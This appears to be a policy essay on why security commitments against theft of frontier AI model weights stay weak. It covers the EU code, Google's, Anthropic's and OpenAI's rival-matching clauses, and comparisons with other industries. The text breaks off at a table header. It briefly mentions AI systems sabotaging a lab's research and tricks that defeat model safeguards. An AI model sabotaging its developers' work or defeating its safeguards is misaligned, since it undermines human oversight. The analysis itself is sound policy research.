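Drafters can produce a weak text without any company refusing a stronger one, for example because they are in a hurry. Haste could explain the September version of the Accord, which executives signed at a lunch, but the task force then had two months to add detail, and its text didn't mention theft. Haste can't explain the EU code, whose drafters worked for about ten months and published it about ten weeks after the AI Act's 2 May deadline. They had already written the SL3 requirement, and leaving it in would have been quicker.

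By December 2024, the EU drafters had RAND's levels and cited one. Having no standard to cite was a reasonable excuse in 2023, but it can't explain why they later dropped that level. A failure to understand the level can't explain it either, since RAND was among the groups they consulted.

Secrecy is a poor explanation too, since Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI have all named classes of attacker in public. Under the EU code, companies send their reports to the AI Office, which has to keep them confidential. The code's second draft also let companies leave security details out of anything they published if disclosing them would weaken their defences. Secrecy may well explain why the published policies under the Seoul commitments contain so few technical details, but it doesn't explain why five of them don't specify which attackers they are meant to stop.

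Legal caution is a much better explanation for the EU code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the drafting groups mentioned "challenging legal constraints". The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure, and the final code copies that phrase almost exactly. Legal caution would also explain why the code stopped covering unpublished algorithms, which the Act doesn't mention. A lawyer might have worried about tying a legal duty to a study by RAND, a private American institute, especially since RAND warned against treating its lists as a complete standard.

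Still, the law didn't require the drafters to remove SL3. Companies can comply with the Act without following the code, so the code could have named SL3 as a level that regulators would accept as adequate and let companies argue for something else. Industry had also asked the drafters to stay closer to the Act's wording. Legal caution and company resistance were both reasons to remove SL3, and the drafts don't show which mattered more.

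Infeasibility explains why none of the three texts requires SL4 or SL5. In its sample policy for the third draft, METR calls for SL4 or above for a model that can automate much of AI research, but concedes that the necessary measures "have not yet been developed", so a company can't honestly promise to have them by next year. Infeasibility is a weaker explanation for the absence of SL3. When the EU drafters dropped it in 2025, most frontier labs were already moving towards it by Thiergart's estimate, and enforcement was still a year away. Meeting SL3 would have been expensive, and some labs might have been late, but it was feasible.

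The best explanation for the Accord is that the government wanted little from it. Basu described the text as deliberately light-touch, and Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks presented the signatures as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If the organiser is content with a short, general text, no company has to use its veto. This explanation fits the EU less well, because the drafters chosen by the AI Office asked for SL3 twice before it was dropped from the final text. The Commission could have grown less ambitious in the meantime, but we can't tell from the drafts alone.

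Legal caution and resistance from companies are the two explanations that best fit the EU code, and both may be true. Some evidence supports resistance, including an objection to the weight measures and many meetings with the companies whose signatures the Commission wanted. The evidence does not include a document in which a company that later signed the code rejects SL3. Companies' comments on the third draft would be the best place to look for one.

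### At the weakest signatory's level, or below it?

If an agreement requires less than even its most reluctant signatory would accept, something other than that signatory's reluctance must explain the gap. The three agreements differ on this point.

Seoul's common requirement for weight security is close to zero, which matches the policies of the least specific signatories. Naver's policy contains nothing about protecting weights, and eight companies had no policy. Some of the twenty signatories might have refused to sign if a stricter clause had been mandatory. But several of the twenty train models that few states would bother to steal, so the organisers could have set a security level for the few leading labs and asked less of the others.

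The EU code probably requires more than its weakest signatory was doing in 2025, since it seems unlikely that every signatory already ran integrity tests on staff and kept a register of every device that held its weights. Having a law in the background therefore seems to have produced a more demanding text, as the theory predicts. The text is more demanding in the measures it lists and the reports it requires to a regulator, but each company still chooses its level of protection, within whatever the AI Office will accept. Tightening the code later may also require new signatures, since the preamble to the third draft left companies free to decide whether to sign any update.

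On weight security, the Accord falls below the level of all six signatories. It doesn't mention theft, although Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had each already published a policy that covers weight security. Nvidia's policy, among the least demanding, promised to restrict access to the weights of frontier models to essential staff before release and to have "rigorous security protocols" in place. The Accord could have repeated that promise without asking any of the six for anything new, so a reluctant signatory is a poor explanation for the omission. More likely, the Accord was written with models that break into other systems in mind, and nobody with influence over the text insisted on adding theft.

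## Why do companies tie their own security to what rivals do?

A company can set its own security policy without its rivals' consent. Google could commit to SL4 tomorrow, and Meta couldn't veto it. If the need for consent were the only thing keeping requirements low, companies' own policies would be much stricter than the joint texts. Some are a little stricter, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each made some of their own requirements depend on what their rivals do.

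Google has a peer-matching clause, which lets it treat its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable rivals. Anthropic has made conditional commitments, which are promises to adopt a measure only if certain others do too. OpenAI has kept the right to lower its requirements if a competitor builds a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A poorly protected lab can therefore influence how much security another lab requires of itself, even if the two never negotiate.

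### Google's peer-matching clause

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google recommended some of its protections for the whole industry. It added that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Version 3.1, from April 2026, drops that sentence but has a more specific one. Once a model reaches one of the dangerous capabilities in the framework, Google can accept the risk of theft if it applies the recommended security level, or if it judges its security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google can also accept the risk if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

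Google doesn't specify which rivals count. Suppose three other labs have comparable models and protect them at SL2, SL3 and SL4. Google would need SL4 if it had to match all three, but SL2 would be enough if it had to match only one.

Another passage in version 3.1 favours the lower reading. Google may adjust a recommended level if, for example, its model isn't meaningfully different from publicly available models "that have weaker security applied", because stronger security would then bring little benefit. Version 2.0, from 2025, had a similar exception, but its example depended on similar, widely available models not having demonstrably contributed to severe risks, rather than on how well they were secured.

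Google also compares itself with rivals when deciding whether it has done enough to stop customers from misusing a model for weapons or cyberattacks. It leaves rivals out of that decision for models that speed up or automate AI research, but keeps the peer-matching clause for the security of those models' weights.

So the clause applies even to SL4, which Google wants the whole field to adopt for models that can automate AI research. Suppose Google trains such a model next year, when OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable ones and still work at about SL3, as they did in the December 2026 reports. Google could protect its model at SL3 and call that adequate under its policy. It might well do more, but its SL4 recommendation wouldn't require it to.

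### What Anthropic moved out of its own commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. For models much more capable than those of the time, it referred to a security standard called ASL-4. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund say Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4, but they treat its security part as equivalent to RAND's SL4.

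Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of the table's four capability thresholds involve theft. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, dates from July and keeps the same structure.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
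|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work that AI checks for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, with controls that bind even the chief executive |

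Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendation for known weapons. For the other two thresholds in the table, it lists SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry, and it says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also thinks the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible thieves who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so if a powerful state joined such a regime, labs could plan for a weaker attacker.

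Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It writes that if one company paused to put protections in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's old commitments had an exception for rivals too. Williams and Freund trace it to 2023, when Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it had used the exception, Anthropic would have made the case to the US government for regulation. Its commitments were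 therefore always conditional in principle. Many readers took them as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting those readers.

They identify the starting point as one of the main differences between the old policy and the new one. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could weaken them if others were lax. It now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same level of security if everyone knew how secure every lab was. But labs keep their security private, so Anthropic will often lack the evidence it needs to depart from its starting point. Without that evidence, it stays at the lower level under the new policy, whereas the old policy bound it to the higher one.

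### When Anthropic would do more

An appendix to the 2026 policy lists three situations in which Anthropic would do more because of where its competitors stand. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development if necessary for as long as it has a significant lead.
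- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument. It will then match or exceed their overall protection and delay development until it can.
- **One competitor has found a better measure.** The measure reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

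Suppose four labs have highly capable models, and three protect them at SL4 while the fourth protects them at SL2. Anthropic, as a fifth lab, isn't ahead, and it can't say that all its competitors are careful. It would still have to try to match the three better labs' security if it could do so at a similar cost, but it could keep training in the meantime. If the fourth lab were also at SL4, Anthropic would have to stop and wait for better security.

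So the strongest commitment depends on the least protected competitor and on a demanding threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't reach this threshold merely because AI progress would be much slower without AI's help. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the threshold hasn't been crossed, unless the models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

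Anthropic put some limits on using its rivals as an excuse. If it partly justifies going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger others already pose, it must describe how its protections compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major part of the justification, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve. Google's peer-matching clause has no comparable conditions.

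### What stayed, and what changed about insiders

Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 didn't lower any protection Anthropic already had. The company still promises to maintain ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the security measures it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, including temporary access to the weights with another employee's approval, research tools that don't expose the weights, fake weights to catch intruders, and searches of its offices for listening devices. The list was non-binding, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic intended then than of what it does now.

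By April 2026 Anthropic had also launched the first of its "moonshot" projects, which look for unconventional ways to defend against the best-resourced attackers. This commits Anthropic to doing research, which a company can do alone, but not to reaching any particular level of security.

Anthropic did lower the security standard in an earlier revision, on 14 May 2025, by narrowing the range of insiders that ASL-3 has to stop. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect later that month. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the change moved ASL-3 further from it.

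Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. On weapons, it was worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than from theft. It judged that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the model's weights. On automated research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging its work, which generally doesn't require theft.

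The argument about weapons has a gap, because an employee who steals the weights and publishes them gives everyone a model whose safeguards they can remove, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. One such theft would be enough, although it is less likely when few people are able to steal the weights.

A company can lower its own standard for reasons unrelated to competitors, either because it has changed its mind about a threat or because a deadline is close, so it would be a mistake to blame every weak requirement on the weakest rival.

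### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for models that could cause severe harm through biology and chemistry, through cyberattacks, or by improving AI itself. Its section on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards.

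To adjust its requirements under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back this up. Fortune (2025) reported that critics soon objected to the sentence in which OpenAI announced the clause, "we may adjust our requirements". That sentence sounds worse without the conditions that followed it in the announcement.

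The clause probably covers the security of model weights, though it doesn't mention them. OpenAI uses the word "safeguards" inconsistently. In some places it lists "safeguards and security controls" as separate things, which would leave weight security outside the clause. But the text better supports counting security controls as safeguards. OpenAI's table of required safeguards begins with security controls for every High threshold, and the section right after the clause defines additional safeguards as "safety and security controls".

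Using it that way would be hard, though. Anyone with an account can find out whether a rival's model answers dangerous questions, but OpenAI would need a leak, a public breach or the rival's cooperation to confirm rigorously that the rival guards its weights badly. To prove that its own security was better, OpenAI would have to describe defences that both companies prefer to keep secret.

The clause may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement since.

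The rewrite matters for security because the 2025 text lists security controls only for High models. For Critical models, the most dangerous category, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified a suitable standard. It is unclear whether that standard will be fixed or adjustable.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU code and California's law on frontier AI, lists encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights. Its rules for accepting risk don't mention what rivals do, while OpenAI's other framework makes allowances for bad competitors. The difference may only reflect what lawyers put into a compliance document.

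Meta and xAI don't mention rivals in the promises about weight theft that METR quotes from their policies. But Meta promises only what is "commercially practicable", so if rivals spend little on security and release models faster as a result, Meta can more easily argue that expensive security isn't practicable.

### Two labs that match each other

A small example shows what happens when peer-matching becomes common. Labs G and H have equally capable models. Each has a policy that recommends security of 70, on the same invented scale from 0 to 100 as before, and each has a peer-matching clause. A lab's security, s, is then adequate if it reaches 70 or at least equals the other lab's. For Lab G:

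s(G) ≥ 70 or s(G) ≥ s(H).

The rule for Lab H is the same with the letters swapped.

| Lab G | Lab H | Is G's security adequate? | Is H's security adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 40 | Yes, it matches H | Yes, it matches G |
| 15 | 15 | Yes, it matches H | Yes, it matches G |
| 70 | 40 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 40 | Yes, it exceeds H | No |

Two labs that judge their security against each other's always comply with their policies when they are equally secure, whether both are at 70 or both at 15. Suppose Labs G and H start at 40, the level recommended for their old models. Their new models reach a more dangerous capability, and both policies now recommend 70. Each lab sees that the other is at 40 and concludes that its own 40 is adequate, so both comply without improving their security.

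The rule can also maintain or raise security. If both labs are at 70, neither can drop to 60 without breaking its policy. If Lab G goes from 40 to 70 for its own reasons, Lab H has to follow. When the two labs differ, as in the last row of the table, H can rise to 50 or G can drop to 40, and either would satisfy both policies. The clause doesn't favor either option, but dropping is cheaper.

OpenAI's condition that it must be more protective than the other developer makes a surprisingly big difference. Suppose each lab may stay below 70 only if it is strictly better than the other. They can't both be better, so at least one is in breach until both reach 70. If both start at 40 and G moves to 41, H has to move to 42, and so on. Both labs still end up at 70 if only one has the stricter wording, because the other has to keep matching it.

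This works only while each lab can see the other's security and has no other lab to compare itself with. Suppose there is also a Lab T, with an equally capable model, security of 20 and no policy. If the others may choose T for comparison, G can go down to 20 and H, whose wording is stricter, to 21. The least protected lab has then set the reference point for both of them without committing to anything. OpenAI's actual clause also requires that a change not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which would be hard to reconcile with a cut from 70 to 21, though a lab could still defend a series of smaller cuts.

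### Is it worth securing one lab alone?

Google and Anthropic have a serious argument for considering their rivals' security when setting their own, based on the weakest-link problem. A thief who finds one lab well protected can target a less protected one.

The easier it is to steal from a rival, the weaker the case for a company to improve its security alone. Suppose a state tries to steal from both G and H, with a 30% chance of success at G and a 50% chance at H, and the two attempts are independent. Its chance of getting at least one copy is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. If G improves its security so that the chance there falls to 10%, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. The improvement reduces G's own risk by 20 percentage points but the public's by only 10.

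If the chance of theft from H were 90%, the same improvement at G would cut the overall chance only from 93% to 91%. The public benefit equals the improvement at G multiplied by the chance that H's copy stays safe. A lab with careless rivals can therefore spend a lot for a small benefit, though the benefit is zero only if theft from a rival is certain.

The lab also bears the full burden itself. Google accepts that SL4 may have "substantial innovation costs". Williams and Freund describe a less obvious problem, which Anthropic gave as a reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed one. A requirement that a company can't afford to meet alone may lead it to assess risks less honestly.

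Anthropic's worry about falling behind is a separate argument that doesn't depend on theft. Even if the extra security worked perfectly, a lab that paused to build it would lose influence over how others develop AI. This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against strong security, because a lab that starts work on its buildings and chips years ahead may not have to pause at all. The argument also assumes that the lab's influence does more good than its caution, which a lab has an interest in believing.

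The argument about theft from a rival also depends only on whether the capability has leaked at all, but more than one group may be trying to steal it. In the example with a 50% chance of theft at H, the improvement at G cuts the expected number of stolen copies from 0.8 to 0.6, equal to the full 20-point drop in G's own risk. If one state has already robbed H, a second state that robs G becomes another holder, with its own plans for the model and its own weak security. Each new holder might misuse the weights, publish them or lose them to somebody else.

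The value of guarding a model's weights also depends on whether a rival's weights are free to download, already stolen or only easy to steal. If anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding a similar one achieves very little. If a state has stolen one, guarding another still keeps that second model from everyone else. If nobody has stolen anything yet, the rival might improve its security next month, and a lab that had relaxed its own would have taken a risk for nothing. Google's exception for publicly available models with weaker security doesn't distinguish these cases, since a model can be publicly available through a company's website while its weights are not.

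Comparable labs don't hold identical models either. Two models with similar scores on general tests may differ a lot in biology or hacking, and a lab may use a stronger model internally than the one it sells, so a thief who has Lab H's weights may still want Lab G's. Google's wording, "similar capabilities or risk profiles", allows for this in principle, but someone at Google has to decide what counts as similar, knowing that a broader definition saves money.

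These objections weaken the case for copying a careless rival, but they don't show that a lab should adopt SL4 whatever the others do. If a rival is very careless, reducing risk by a few percentage points may not justify a large loss of research speed. The companies could make a much stronger case by publishing even a rough estimate of both. Neither Google nor Anthropic gives one in its policy.

### GovAI's assessment

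Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI as a whole, reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the collective action problem is real. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for lax rivals when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because relying on the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

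They still think that moving SL4 into the industry column weakens Anthropic's future security commitments. They also think the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. Such a promise costs far less than SL4 and remains useful even if a rival is careless, so the collective action problem is a poor excuse for leaving it out. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

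Companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage alone. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company described this as a competitive sacrifice and asked for shared rules in the same post. A temporary pause is easier for a company to accept alone than a permanent slowdown from strict security.

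Williams and Freund also worry about how rivals will respond. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and eleven other companies followed, many using it as a model. If Anthropic now treats SL4 as something for the whole industry to adopt together, others may drop similar promises without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in return. Williams and Freund hope instead that Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better measures will start a "race to the top". For weight security, that would require a lab to reach SL4 first and show rivals enough of its defences for them to know it had.

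## Have other industries set minimums above existing practice?

Certificate issuers, American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and the countries that produced ozone-destroying gases all tried to agree on a common level of safety with their competitors, as frontier labs must. Three of the four groups ended up well above what most of their members had been doing before, and in each of those three, someone could impose serious consequences on members that refused.

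### Web certificates

A web certificate is a file that lets a browser check it has reached the real site, not an impostor's. Companies called issuers supply certificates to website owners, and each browser maker decides which issuers its browser will trust. Both groups belong to the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that writes minimum requirements for certificates. Ryan Sleevi of Google, in a message quoted by Zacharopoulos (2017), described these requirements as the point of "common agreement of the bare minimum security levels".

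One requirement limits how long a certificate stays valid. The facts in a certificate can go out of date. For example, when a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still be able to impersonate the new one. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but browsers have no fully reliable way to check for revocations, so an expiry date often protects users better. However, shorter lifetimes make more work for website owners, who are the issuers' customers.

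The forum first limited certificates to 60 months, then cut the limit to 39 months from April 2015. In February 2017 Sleevi proposed 398 days. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), 24 issuers voted against the proposal and one, Let's Encrypt, voted for it. The browser makers split two to two. Within weeks the forum instead approved a limit of 825 days in its *Ballot 193* (2017). The ballot's stated purpose was to adopt the level that the failed vote had shown to have a consensus.

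Sleevi tried again in 2019 with a limit of about a year. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) shows that all seven browser makers that voted supported him. The change also needed the support of two-thirds of the issuers that voted, but they opposed it by 20 votes to 11. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) gave Entrust Datacard's reasons for opposing it. He complained that nobody had produced a comprehensive security analysis and that customers disliked the idea. When the issuer DigiCert polled its customers, 81% of those who replied were opposed, and 70% had no automatic way to replace a certificate.

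Apple then went ahead without the issuers' consent. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020), Apple's Clint Wilson announced that the company would enforce a 398-day limit on public certificates issued from 1 September 2020. Google's representative supported the move. In the CA/Browser Forum mailing-list thread *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, a participant explained that Apple would treat longer-lived certificates as a breach of its policy and could stop trusting the issuer altogether, beyond rejecting those certificates.

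Apple made only one of several major browsers, but few website owners would buy a certificate that failed on every iPhone. In July 2020 the forum adopted rules that browser makers had already imposed, with 15 issuers in favour and 4 against, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020). Seven of the 15 had voted against shorter lifetimes the year before. They may have voted in favour while still disliking the limit, because the ballot also covered other rules and defeating it would not have brought back two-year certificates.

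The forum's next cut was much larger. In April 2025, 25 issuers voted for a schedule that lowers the limit on certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records no votes against and five abstentions among issuers. Apple proposed the schedule, and an issuer, Sectigo, was among those who endorsed it. Of the issuers that had voted no in 2019, six voted yes and three abstained. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026, and SSL.com, an issuer, states in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that it has kept to 198 days since 11 March. Helme, in *shorter certificates are coming*, regretted that the dates had slipped since the first proposal, so reaching agreement did delay the cuts somewhat.

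Before Apple acted, the forum could agree only to go from 39 months to 825 days, a cut of about 30%. Apple's limit cut the maximum by a further 52%, and the 2025 schedule will cut it by another 88%. Issuers may have supported the 2025 schedule because they had come to accept the shorter limit after living with it, but they also knew that browser makers could impose the schedule anyway. Alden (2017) had quoted a warning that browser makers could act alone in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, when he cast the issuer Comodo's vote against the first proposal. The votes alone don't show how much each reason mattered.

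Unlike the bargaining model, the forum never required unanimity, so a single reluctant issuer could not have blocked a stricter minimum. But in 2017 nearly all the issuers were reluctant, so leaving out the least willing one would have made no difference. A stricter minimum had to come from a company that did not sell certificates.

Anyone can read a certificate's expiry date, so violations are easy to find. GoDaddy issued several certificates that exceeded the new limit on the day it took effect or soon after, and Sleevi reported them publicly in *GoDaddy*, with a link to an example. It is harder to say how many attacks the shorter limits have prevented. Supporters of the ballots gave reasons to expect a benefit but did not estimate its size.

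### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, officials saw each nuclear utility as an "island unto itself", according to *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of what followed. The accident hurt every utility. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counted 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence.

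A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter federal rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and whose board is mostly their own chief executives. The most detailed account of why INPO's standards were stronger than this structure would suggest comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill.

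In 2010 INPO covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites, and inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for that one visit. They spent two weeks analysing plant data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and looked at maintenance, training and management as well as equipment.

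INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1 and most of the others a 2. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president showed the 26 chief executives every site's grade at a private meeting. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. Executives with better plants sometimes lent staff to help.

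Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, also charged less to insure sites with top grades. It required any utility that left INPO to show how it would get equivalent oversight, though none had ever left. In its account of the system as of 2019, the federal nuclear regulator (NRC) describes INPO's standards as often stricter than the law. INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but a suspended utility would have had trouble getting insurance.

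INPO took most of a decade to gain this influence. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and wrote more letters, but got no satisfactory response. Its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. By the National Commission's account, the rest of the industry took INPO seriously from then on. INPO still depended heavily on the NRC, because it could not close a plant itself.

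Safety improved a great deal, from an average of almost 2.5 significant events per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, according to the NRC's *Trends in Nuclear Plant Performance*. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC was tightening its own oversight in the same years, and in a later staff paper the NRC attributed the gains of the 1990s to both INPO and its own work. Every utility belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

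Rees took his title from the executives' belief that they were hostages of each other. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that they thought a disaster at one plant would damage the whole industry. Devanney, a commentator, puts more emphasis on money, arguing that federal liability law had made the plants one another's insurers and that their owners noticed this only after the accident. Either way, a careful utility could lose a great deal because of a careless one, so it had a reason to pay for inspections of both.

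### Chemicals and oil

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year Canadian chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care, a programme in which companies promise to keep improving their health, safety and environmental performance. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The association could expel a company that didn't comply, but the company could still make and sell chemicals.

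Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the American programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members' and non-members' emissions from 1987 to 1996, using the figures that US plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and allowed for each plant's size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and if anything improved more slowly.

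A simple comparison of emissions could have been misleading, because companies with a pollution problem had more reason to want to benefit from the programme's reputation. Comparing rates of improvement reduces this bias but does not remove it. The data also end years before the American association began requiring certification by outside auditors, so the result applies to the programme when companies largely vouched for themselves.

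The National Commission judged Responsible Care more favorably. It cited an analysis in which pressure from leading firms' executives on laggards at industry meetings mattered more than the threat of expulsion. Both accounts could be true, since executives may well have pressed each other to adopt the codes without doing much to reduce emissions. The chief executives of INPO's member companies also relied on peer pressure, but they saw each plant's grade, written by people who had spent two weeks there.

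Offshore drilling fits Underdal's law even better. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for the industry and also lobbied for it. An industry representative told the National Commission that these standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could easily meet. The federal regulator then based its own rules on them, so what the companies would accept also limited the law.

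From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in wells, weather or record-keeping might explain part of the gap, but a company's general attitude to safety can't easily explain why the same company does better elsewhere under stricter rules.

### The ozone treaty

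Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use and production of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century. Scientists already had reason to think this would not be enough. But output had been growing again, so even halving it was a real change for most producers.

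The members tightened the limits considerably within a few years. In London in 1990 they agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries got about ten more years. World production of CFCs has since fallen almost to zero, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose export customers and, if it made no CFCs of its own, its suppliers. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer members also covered poorer countries' extra cost of switching to substitutes, much like the compensation for Lab 1 in the bargaining model. Large countries such as China and India joined only after the fund was agreed.

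The treaty also made its limits easier to tighten later. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it. They have preferred to decide by consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical is harder, because the change binds only the countries that ratify it.

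Events outside the treaty also helped, so its design explains only part of what followed. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1988, after stronger evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone, the largest producer, DuPont, said it would stop making them. Substitutes also cost less than many people had feared.

### Can a low first floor rise later?

The ozone treaty is good evidence that a shared minimum can rise above existing practice. Its members first promised to halve their use of CFCs, and less than three years later they promised to end it. The maximum lifetime of web security certificates has also fallen, from 60 months to 200 days so far. Both cases fit Chacha and Nussipov's view of follow-up trade agreements.

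The first ozone agreement's requirements were low only compared with what the atmosphere needed. It still required producers to do something new, and it set baselines, dates and a way to change the numbers. The 2023 White House pledge on model weights has none of these. Its standard is "appropriately secure", which has no number that labs could vote to raise from 50% to 100%.

Limits on certificate lifetimes are a less encouraging example. The forum had a numerical limit from the start and members could revise it at any time, but they twice voted down a limit of about a year. Experience with the existing minimum did not make them willing to accept one that strict. They accepted it only after Apple had ruled out longer-lived certificates. In Responsible Care, nearly a decade of membership gave companies no measurable advantage over those that had never joined.

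A low minimum can also make a higher one less likely. For years, the American Petroleum Institute opposed a federal requirement for full safety management systems and preferred voluntary recommendations. A government may see less need to write a stricter standard where an industry already has its own. So a weak first agreement might be a step towards a strong one or a substitute for it. In these cases, a later increase seems to have depended more on who could punish refusal than on how long the first agreement had been in force.

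### The cases side by side

| Case | Practice before | New minimum | Who could penalise refusal | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
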